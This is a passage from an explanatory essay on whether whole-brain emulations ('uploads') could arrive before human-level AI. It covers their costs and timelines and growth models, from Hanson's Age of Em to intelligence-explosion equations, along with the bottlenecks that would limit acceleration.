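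Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei agreed that AI was not yet as capable as Patel's argument required. The slow uptake of existing AI therefore does not prove Patel wrong about software workers who could do everything a person can. Amodei's best evidence is that small start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies do, although both buy the same product. Missing abilities cannot easily explain that gap, unless the tool copes much worse with the older and messier software of large firms. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* sides with Amodei and suggests imagining that nobody ever released another AI model. If diffusion were only an excuse, people would then find hardly any new uses for the models they already had, which seems very unlikely.

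Part of Patel's argument applies better to uploads than to AI. He complained that AI could not learn his preferences over six months as a human video editor does. An uploaded editor could, because it would learn as the original editor did. The comparison with immigrants also suits uploads, since managers already know how to supervise people and what to expect from them.

Other advantages on Patel's list would not carry over so easily. Early uploads could not merge what they had learned, and they would have to read a company's messages the way a person does. Reading ten million words would take about 670 hours at an ordinary speed, or nearly seven hours with a 100-fold speed-up, and the upload would forget most of them. The legal and security checks that Amodei described would also apply to uploads, and a firm would have to consider their consent and rights.

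Immigrants can start work quickly partly because they usually take jobs that already exist. A firm could also put uploads into its existing jobs and change nothing else, but it might then gain as little as the factory owners who changed only the engine.

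## How near brain emulation is, and whether AI comes first

Nobody has yet uploaded a human mind. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating a human brain on a computer. They estimated that this would take between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second, depending on how much biological detail the model must include. El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers of the 2020s, performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>. That is more than a thousand times the speed the simplest model needs, but the most detailed would need a computer hundreds of billions of times faster.

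Researchers still don't know how much detail a brain emulation needs. They have made more progress on the practical work of scanning a brain's wiring, inferring how each cell and synapse behaves, and running the model.

### Scanning, inferring and running

Mapping the wiring of nervous systems has become much cheaper. In 1986 biologists published the first complete wiring map of an animal, the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The map cost roughly $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

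Most of the remaining labour goes into checking the software that traces each neuron through thousands of images. It sometimes cuts one neuron in two or joins two together, and people can need 40 hours or more to find the mistakes in a single mouse neuron. Schons (2026) reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a new tracing program from Google reduces this checking about 80-fold. Researchers can also soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to many times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses.

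Inferring how the cells behave is much harder. A wiring map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or how easily the receiving cell fires. Some signals do not follow the wiring at all. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on single neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded. Across more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often differed from what the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

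Recordings from living neurons help to correct a model, but researchers can record only about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, and no foreseeable method would reach them all. So for mammals, researchers will have to predict a cell's behaviour largely from its structure. There is some evidence that they can, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex is a good guide to its strength.

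Running a very large model is already possible if accuracy doesn't matter. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs, which also run AI). It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The team had to guess the wiring from medical scans too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron far too few synapses. The simulation did not reproduce a recognisable person.

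### What the animal models can do

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | Learning, and most other behaviour |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished in 2025 | Swimming to follow moving scenery | Hunting and learning |
| Fruit fly | 166,000, including the nerve cord | Complete | Circuits for feeding and grooming | Courtship and learning |
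| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly checked | Activity in patches of the visual cortex | The rest of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Very coarse patterns of activity | Nearly everything |

The fly models are the most impressive and have attracted the most exaggeration. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled nearly every neuron in a fly's brain. They gave all the neurons the same electrical properties and fitted just one number, which set how strongly every synapse acted. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that a real fly uses to extend its feeding tube. They compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% were right. This is remarkable for such a crude model, and it suggests that a fly's wiring determines a lot of its behaviour. But most of the model's neurons were silent during the tests,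 and the model had no body.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds shares, presented a simulated fly brain in a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) called the fly the first animal with a working digital brain and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure probably comes from the 2024 study, which tested predictions about neural circuits, not how well a body walked. *The Fly in the Machine* also reports that the simulated fly cannot form memories.

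In September 2026 Google and its partners published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that programmers soon had the fly brain playing video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not show the fly's wiring turning sights into movements. A simulated fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. Other demonstrations relied on so much extra trained software that the wiring hardly mattered. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault wrote. He still considers the map valuable, because the nerve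 cord carries commands to the muscles and could connect a model brain to a model body.

The lack of memory in most current brain models is the most serious gap for the argument about adoption. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that most of these models keep the strength of their synapses fixed. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but much less about how its connections change over hours and days. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to compare the same synapse before and after a lesson. With fixed synapses, an uploaded engineer might answer a question about a bridge but could not learn a new design program, however fast the upload ran. If the rules for learning were slightly wrong, the upload might, according to the memo, resemble a person on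 long-term medication, recognisably the same but with altered emotions and learning.

Sceptics often ask why there is still no convincing digital worm, forty years after the worm's nervous system was mapped. Schons replies that worms are hard to study. They twist as they crawl, and even when researchers hold them still, the best recordings cover only about half their neurons. A larger animal may therefore be easier in some ways, but methods developed for one species may not work on the next.

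### What a mouse or a human would cost

Schons, a doctor who helped lead the 2025 report on brain emulation, bases the following estimates on technical trends and dozens of conversations with experts.

| | Insect or young fish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convincing emulation | About 2029 to 2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Cost | About $100 million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions of dollars |
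| How far off the estimate could easily be | Not given | Ten times the cost, ten years later | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |
| GPUs needed to run a simple version | One | About 20 | About 20,000 |

The mouse and human estimates assume that the work on smaller animals succeeds and that equipment gets cheaper. Schons calculates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

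Forecasts in this field change quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that a mouse wiring map would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion, mainly for checking. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, so the newer forecast is untested. An earlier effort, the Blue Brain Project, set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, but several of its goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

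Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic rather than a copy of a particular person, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains. Unlike Hanson's uploads, it would have no individual's memories or career to continue, and someone might have to educate it before it could work.

Early uploads would also be expensive to run. Schons and the memo both estimate that one upload at human speed would need about 20,000 GPUs, though the memo assumes a more detailed model and a more efficient way of running it. The main constraint is the memory needed to store the state of the synapses. On the memo's figures, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads if they did nothing else. These calculations are rough, many were made with an AI model's help, and the true requirement could be far higher if uploads need to include more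 biological detail.

If a GPU costs $2 an hour, an upload would cost $40,000 an hour. Computing would have to become 800 times cheaper for the upload to compete with a worker paid $50 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the processing power of chips has tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown only 1.6-fold every two years. The 800-fold reduction would take about 12 years if prices fell at the first rate and about 28 years at the second.

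### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad asked how likely it was that someone would create a "digital mind", defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They told participants to count only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

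The median answers were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The median probability that digital minds are possible at all was 90%.

The definition of a digital mind used for these numbers covers conscious AI as well as brain simulations, so they are not forecasts of uploading alone. Participants thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI system built by machine learning. They would presumably put the chance of uploading by 2050 well below 50%. The definition also excludes an upload that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing, even though it could do the same work.

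Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the American public gave 2050 as the median date for an even chance of AI with subjective experience. That makes the sample look less unusual, but neither group was forecasting brain scans. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says emulation is probably a few decades away. But one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report, so the estimate is not independent.

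Most survey participants (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

### Hanson's bet on uploads

Hanson's scenario depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. When he defended *The Age of Em*, he estimated that at past rates of progress AI researchers would need two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical part of their field, while he expected uploads within roughly a century. He knew that people were excited by recent AI systems, but he remembered earlier demonstrations that had seemed just as impressive at the time.

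This assumption now looks very weak. The best AI systems already do software work that takes a human expert many hours, while the most advanced brain models can't reproduce everything a worm does. Uploads could in theory still come first, because AI can't yet do every job a person can, but AI progress would probably have to stall for decades for that to happen.

Other critics accepted that uploads might come first but thought their era would be too short to matter. They argued that a million copies of the best AI researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, might finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that so many fast uploads would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He added that research has diminishing returns. In some fields, progress seems to rise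 only with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make only ten times as much progress.

The reply about cost is the stronger one, because even if the square-root rule applied to all the researchers in the critics' scenario, three centuries of work would take only about eight hours.

Hanson assumed that AI improves in step with the rest of the economy. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of AI progress would correspond to 20 doublings. If uploads arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. He thought an upload economy might double every month, which would leave ten months before human-level AI. He expected typical uploads to experience at least a century of subjective time in each doubling, so they would live through at least a thousand years before human-level AI arrived.

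The calculation is sensitive to how much AI progress remains. If uploads arrived when AI was five years from human level at the pace of progress before uploads, a third of a doubling would be left. The age of uploads would then last ten days, or about 33 subjective years. If AI arrived first, there would be no age of uploads.

AI also doesn't have to improve at the same rate as the economy. Investors can put hundreds of billions of dollars into one field, as they recently have with AI, while others grow slowly. Hanson argued, correctly, that the same money and fast workers could speed up many other fields too, but people may not spread them evenly.

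### If AI comes first

AI could make uploading unnecessary for faster progress, because companies can already copy AI systems and run them quickly without scanning anybody. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of AI "digital minds" by the early 2030s. Shiller counts systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they are conscious, and admits that the total could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A company would probably have little reason to run one upload on 20,000 GPUs if an AI could do the same work on far fewer, though it might trust the upload more because it would know more about the values of a particular human. The memo concludes that uploads used in this way during the arrival of AGI would probably come too late and cost too much.

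AI could also help uploading arrive sooner. Schons expects it to help a great deal with some steps, but doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of stages, many of them limited by chemistry. In the memo's scenario, a superintelligent AI removes every delay except the physical ones. Researchers would still have to grow neurons to study how they learn, which takes months, then test the method on a mouse before scanning a human. The memo's estimate, assuming about $10 billion of equipment, is six months if everything works the first time and, more realistically, over a year. The timeline depends heavily on how many attempts fail. A failed mouse test might add a couple of months, but a failed human scan would destroy the brain it was meant to preserve.

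If AI were already doing most of the inventing, people might still want to upload themselves to keep up, as Kurzweil hoped to do by merging with machines. This would require far more scans than Hanson's scenario. An economy could run on copies of a thousand people, but everyone who wanted to keep up would need their own scan. The memo estimates that scanning one brain in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers and about 16,000 microscopes, with components costing $1 billion to $2 billion. If the microscopes lasted four years and scanned one brain a year, they would cost at least $250 million per person scanned. At that price, scanning a million people would cost $250 trillion, about twice what the world economy produces in a year.

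## How copyable minds could make growth accelerate

An economy that ran on copies of a few people would gain from their ideas as well as their labour, and the main argument for runaway progress depends on those ideas. Faster adoption would not be enough, because in the Nelson-Phelps model it brings only a one-time gain. *Accelerating growth*, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, requires the technological frontier to advance faster and faster, and the simplest way to achieve that is to keep adding minds.

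### How falling birth rates broke the loop

For most of history, people who found a better way to farm could feed more children. Some of those children had ideas of their own, so output rose again and fed still more people. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth over the past million years had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive.

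Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, a change called the *demographic transition*. Extra output now made people richer instead of more numerous. Karnofsky argues in *The Duplicator* that this broke the loop and stopped growth from accelerating. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find moderately strong support for this kind of theory. Such a theory implies that output should grow more slowly when population does, which fits the later twentieth century. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that institutions may explain more of history than population size does.

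Money can't easily restore the loop in which more output leads to more people and more ideas, because raising a child takes two decades and a great deal of the parents' time. A copy of an upload would need only a computer to run on. Extra output could be spent on computers to run more copies, so more output would again mean more people having ideas.

### A small economy with a copying machine

Karnofsky borrows the Duplicator from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. In his version, it makes an instant adult copy of anyone who steps inside. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods in the first year, and every ten units pay for one more copy. The 100 people also have five new ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, and productivity rises by another 5%.

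The table continues the example in three ways. Without copying, 100 people become 5% more productive every year. In the next column they make copies, but productivity still rises by 5% a year, which would happen if ideas became harder to find as fast as the population grew. In the last column, every 20 people have one idea a year and each idea raises productivity by 1%, so a larger population invents faster.

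| Year | Output without copying | Output with copying, productivity up 5% a year | Output with copying, more people having more ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 116 | 116 |
| 5 | 122 | 183 | 189 |
| 10 | 155 | 439 | 607 |
| 15 | 198 | 1,235 | 6,429 |
| 20 | 253 | 4,236 | About 8 billion |

Growth accelerates in both columns with copying. In the first of these, it rises from about 16% to 30% a year, because each person produces more and so can pay for more copies. In the last column, the extra people also speed up invention, and output grows about 660-fold in the final year.

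The example leaves out land and raw materials, and it assumes that people put every idea to use within a year. If each turn of the loop took ten years, output would take 190 years to reach the last row. Slow adoption could therefore delay growth even in an economy of copied minds.

### When growth accelerates

Economists often describe the production of ideas with this equation:

dA/dt = k L<sup>a</sup> A<sup>b</sup>

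Here A is the level of frontier technology, not technology in use as in the catch-up models. L is the number of researchers, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1/2, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of progress, partly because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Old discoveries can help researchers make new ones, but they also leave fewer easy ideas to find.

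Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, k L<sup>a</sup> A<sup>b−1</sup>. If b is below 1, this rate falls as technology improves, unless the number of researchers rises. Suppose that number grows at a rate n, whatever happens to technology. Growth then settles at:

growth rate of A = an/(1 − b)

If a is 1/2 and b is −1/2, technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. When the number of researchers grows 3% a year, technology grows 1% a year, and that rate does not rise.

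Copying changes the assumption about L. Suppose better technology pays for more researchers, so that L rises in proportion to A<sup>m</sup>. If m is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles their number. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = k A<sup>am+b</sup>

Growth accelerates if am + b is greater than 1. If the excess is e, the growth rate rises in proportion to A<sup>e</sup>, and technology becomes infinite after 1/(eg) years, where g is the initial growth rate.

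With e at 0.5 and g at 2%, that takes 100 years. The first doubling of technology takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. After 50 years, technology is four times as advanced as at the start and growing at 4% a year. After 90 years it is 100 times as advanced and growing at 20%, and after 99 years it is 10,000 times as advanced and growing at 200%.

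### Why nothing becomes infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was a little over eight billion.

Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on how good the technology can get, will prevent that. The equation may still describe a long stretch of history well. If it held for the first 90 years of the example and then failed, technology would have improved 100-fold, compared with sixfold at a steady 2% a year.

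Ord calls the time each turn of the loop takes the *generation time*. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. In the Duplicator table each turn takes a year, so every figure is finite, even in the last column. Ord adds that some growth is faster than any exponential but still doesn't reach infinity by any fixed date. The middle column, with steady 5% productivity growth, is an example.

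### What estimates of research productivity imply

The best-known estimate of how hard ideas are to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated a/(1 − b), which is how fast technology grows relative to research effort, at about a third for the American economy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) collects several other estimates. One pair of economists put the ratio at 3/5 after allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. Companies that copied only their best researchers would avoid that fall. For computer chips, the ratio may be as high as 5 if chip designers gained nothing from progress in other industries.

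The ratio alone does not determine e, which also depends on a and m. The value of m depends on what the uploads do. If they do all the research while people still do everything else, output and the number of uploads the economy can afford both rise in proportion to technology, so m is 1.

If uploads also work in factories, shops and farms, using robot bodies where necessary, the extra output can be used to add workers, who produce still more. Suppose output is proportional to A K<sup>s</sup>, where K is the stock of uploads and machines, and s is the share of production due to things the economy can multiply rather than fixed things such as land. If K rises in step with output, K is proportional to A<sup>1/(1−s)</sup>, so m is 1/(1 − s). A share of 75% gives an m of 4, and a share of 95% gives 20.

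The table takes a as 1/2 and starts from growth of 2% a year.

| What uploads do | a/(1 − b) | m | e | Years until the equation gives infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 1/3 | 1 | −1 | Never |
| Research only, copying the best researchers | 3/5 | 1 | −0.33 | Never |
| Research only, if all research were like chip design | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 125 |
| Research and production, s = 75% | 1/3 | 4 | 0.5 | 100 |
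| Research and production, s = 95% | 1/3 | 20 | 8.5 | 6 |

The last figure is not a forecast, because it assumes that the economy can build uploads and machines as soon as it can afford them. With an m of 20, their number would have to grow by 40% a year from the first day. A different value of a would change the size of e in every row but not its sign, which depends only on m and the ratio. The sign determines whether growth accelerates.

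Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for full automation uses a slightly more exact ratio of 0.32, so growth accelerates if s is above 0.68. Land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so if uploads and machines could do all human work, s would be about 0.95, well above the threshold. Uploads who only did research would probably not make growth accelerate, unless research in general became as rewarding as it has been in chips. The third premise therefore depends on uploads taking over most ordinary work as well as invention.

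### A jump in output or a lasting change

Hanson objected that enhancement would raise output once but not the long-run growth rate. The same could be true of running minds faster.

The equation supports this objection if the speed-up happens only once. Suppose every researcher suddenly thinks 100 times faster. With *a* at 1/2, that has the same effect as employing 100 times as many researchers, and growth rises tenfold, say from 2% to 20%. But the researchers use up the easier ideas more quickly, and growth sinks back to 2%. With a ratio of a third, technology ends up about 4.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. A single batch of copies would similarly bring a huge gain without making growth accelerate for ever.

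The objection does not apply to copying when each rise in output funds further copies and e is above zero. For the same reason, it would not apply to an economy that spent its extra output on faster computers to speed up the same uploads.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson gave three reasons why a workforce of copyable minds would bring more than a single jump in growth. Companies could make workers much faster than parents can raise them, which he thought could double or quadruple growth. The cost of computing had also long been falling faster than the economy grew, so workers who ran on computers would keep getting cheaper. And a growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them, so their price would fall even faster.

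Only the third reason involves a loop. Suppose cheaper computing let the number of upload researchers grow by 30% every year. With a ratio of a third, technology would grow by about 10% a year. That is five times as fast as in the earlier examples, but the growth rate would stay constant.

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) argued that to bring very fast growth, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment, including the worst project still thought worth funding. Free electricity generation would not meet this test, because most of what customers pay for is delivery. Computers had not met it either, partly because they improved much faster than firms could train people who understood both the machines and the business. Copyable workers would come closer than any earlier invention, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries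 and copying a trained upload would remove the training problem that held back computers.

### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek ask what happens if machines can do all the work in production, in research or in both. Their subject is AI, but their equations would apply equally to uploads, which would also be workers that money could buy.

Suppose machines take over production and researchers remain human. If each robot can build one more robot a year, the robot population doubles annually, even if nobody invents anything. If inventors improve the robots until each can build two a year, the population triples annually, so growth accelerates with no change in the number of researchers. With a small fixed requirement for land, growth would instead be steady, though it could be very fast. If land accounted for 5% of production, output would grow 20 times as fast as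 technology, so a 1% annual improvement in technology would produce 20% annual growth.

The effects of automating research alone are less certain. With a ratio of a third, growth would speed up for a while as companies bought more researchers, then settle at half the rate of population growth rather than a third of it. If research depended on experiments that had to be done one after another, growth might also have a ceiling that more copies could not raise. But Trammell and Korinek think even a temporary burst of research could matter, because the researchers might work out how to automate production. In their main model, automating both research and production makes growth accelerate under almost any assumptions.

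By one calculation, AI as efficient as the brain could have run about 10 million virtual researchers on the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026. That is about as many researchers as the world employs, and the total capacity of Nvidia chips has been doubling every ten months. The calculation assumes that a brain's work takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Uploads would need far more computing. The brain-emulation memo gives a figure of about 2,000 uploads on all the world's AI chips. If that number doubled every ten months, it would take about ten years to reach 10 million.

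Erdil and Besiroglu show that a digital workforce could bring very fast growth without any new technology. They call growth "explosive" if the world's output in a year is at least 30% above its previous peak. In their model, an economy saves part of its output and spends it on digital workers and the equipment they use. If it saves 20%, growth exceeds 30% a year as long as the hardware for one digital worker costs no more than about $15,000. A delay of a few years between the investment and the arrival of the new workers would reduce growth only slightly.

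They estimate that AI as efficient as the brain would meet this limit, at about $15,000 per worker. The first uploads would be far too expensive to start a boom, though cheaper ones might. If an early upload needed 20,000 chips at $10,000 each, its hardware would cost $200 million, more than 13,000 times the limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

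### Recent models of AI research

Economists and AI researchers now use the same equation to study AI systems that improve AI. In these models, A measures the software's efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so m is 1 and growth accelerates when a/(1 − b) is above 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an estimate that better software halves the computing power needed to train a given AI about every four and a half months. With that starting rate and an e of 0.5, the equation would reach infinity in about 13 months instead of 100 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar threshold for returns to research. Growth settles at a constant rate if returns equal the threshold, and acceleration sustains itself only if they exceed it.

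Uploads would probably gain less from this route. Their makers might not understand the brain well enough to know which details to leave out, so they would find it harder to make uploads cheaper to run. Uploads could still benefit from better chips.

The supply of computing also limits how much more researchers can achieve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing by thinking more. If they can do so easily, copying them may set off accelerating growth. If thinking and computing are each of little use without the other, copying researchers while the stock of computers stays fixed could set it off only if b were above 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off the same acceleration, which seems unlikely given how steady growth has been.

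*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one can help the others and higher output funds more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough to make growth infinite within six years. This is much less automation than the upload table seems to require, because software starts with a high growth rate and helps speed up the other sectors. The result assumes that these links are as strong in reality as in the model. It still holds when some steps are slow, provided automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

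### Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling

Hanson's own forecast for an upload economy relies more on history than on equations. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided the past two million years into periods of steady growth. The world economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Hanson estimated that industry would eventually cut the doubling time to 6.3 years, but the transition was incomplete and the actual figure was about 15.

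Each period grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the period before hunting. Hanson asked what would happen if another transition brought a similar change. The doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

*Economics Of The Singularity* gave a looser range of a week to a month, based on past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and the actual doubling time of 15 years. But those numbers give three weeks to three months. A week to a month roughly fits the earlier figure of 6.3 years.

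*The Age of Em* settles on a doubling time of one month, which would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. Hanson supported this with an estimate of how fast machines might copy themselves. Some 3D printers could print about half their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if it made the other half as quickly, or in five weeks if that half took ten times as long.

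The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he replied that hundreds of bottlenecks slow real economies, and that even zoning rules could be enough to slow growth. If uploads were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan also gave the claim almost no chance to begin with, and thought a loose historical pattern could not change that. In a shorter review on Econlib, he wrote that the world economy would never double even in a year, and that he would be amazed if uploads doubled its growth rate.

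Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have used the same argument to rule out farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He expected obstacles to delay the upload economy too, and thought the first city or nation to remove them might quickly dominate the world.

This is a good reply to the claim that growth can never change so much, but it doesn't support a figure of one month. Hanson had only three past changes to use, and one was in the size of animal brains. He also used the same method to estimate when the next transition would come. If the industrial period had lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. The data for early periods are also very poor. In an online debate, *does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled this history admitted that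 elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than talking it over.

The growth models support a less extreme outcome than Hanson's forecast. At 30% a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months, roughly 32 times as long as the one month in *The Age of Em*. Growth could exceed 30% and keep accelerating without reaching a monthly doubling. How fast it became would depend on Caplan's bottlenecks, particularly the jobs that copied minds could not do or could not speed up.

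## What would still limit a society of digital minds

If uploads could learn any new tool instantly and start using it the same day, their own slowness would no longer hold progress back, but other limits would remain. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Max More argued that a very fast mind would still need money and the cooperation of slower minds, and would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also have no more imagination than an ordinary person and be no better at following a long chain of reasoning. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a few such minds would change little. Millions working together could bring swift improvements, but the companies and institutions around them would slow the effects.

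In the same discussion, Gregory Benford commented that people who raced ahead might think whatever they liked, but to command anything physical they would have to deal with everyone they had left behind, some of whom would be envious or outraged. Vinge's reply, that the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure, is the best answer to both critics. Uploads that ran their own mines, power stations and chip factories would not have to wait for human suppliers. More had allowed for this, because he expected physical change to be slow only if advanced robots and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) had not arrived first.

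But the uploads would first have to build that infrastructure, working with human partners at the start. Even after that, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how much a slow step matters. Let p be the share of a process that becomes faster, and s the number of times faster it becomes. The whole process speeds up by:

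1/((1 − p) + p/s)

A team that spends 100 weeks developing a battery might spend 90 of them thinking and 10 testing. If the team thinks 1,000 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to about 15 hours, but the tests still take 10 weeks. The whole project goes 9.9 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
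| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once the battery team thinks 1,000 times faster, instant thought would save it only another 15 hours, but halving the length of the tests would save five weeks. Fast minds would therefore have good reason to work on shortening the slow steps, and p would probably rise over time.

The formula gives the time one project takes, not how many projects can run at once. A thousand teams could develop a thousand batteries in the same ten weeks. Working in parallel helps less if each battery depends on lessons from the one before.

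### Experiments that take calendar time

In his Technium essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears one day in 2045. Kelly thinks not much would happen the next day. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything published about them, because the data are not enough. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Researchers could run a simulated cell much faster, but they would have to check it against real ones.

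Kelly was criticising a scenario in which an AI takes only a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of many proteins much faster than a laboratory can measure them. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman cites it as an early sign of how far computation could replace experiments. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years measuring. Fast minds could skip many experiments in fields that already have such data, but in other fields somebody would have to collect the data first.

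Shulman rejects most objections to very fast growth, but he accepts that calendar time could be a limit. Observing 80 years of a human brain's development takes 80 years. He thinks scientists could often avoid such waits by studying people who are already old, growing tissue in a laboratory or running simulations. In chemistry and materials science, they could run huge numbers of experiments in parallel, day and night. He has looked for a slow process that would stop fast growth altogether but hasn't found a good candidate.

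Parallel experiments help most when researchers know in advance what to try. If a thousand alloys each need a week-long test, a thousand laboratories can test them all in a week. Parallel experiments help less when each result determines the next experiment. Suppose every experiment has ten possible results, and each calls for a different follow-up. To finish three rounds in the time of one, researchers would have to run the first experiment, all ten possible second ones and all hundred possible third ones at once, or 111 in total. Finishing ten rounds in that time would take about 1.1 billion experiments. Better theories would reduce the number by ruling out unlikely results, but a long series of experiments with unexpected results would still take a long time.

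### Construction, power and heat

Uploads could move faster as well as think faster if they had smaller bodies. In 1994, Hanson calculated that a body 7 millimetres tall, about 260 times shorter than a person, could complete each movement about 260 times faster because its limbs would have less distance to travel. A brain fast enough to keep up would fit inside the head and use about 16 watts. That much power would make such a small body glow in air, so these uploads might prefer to live underwater to keep cool.

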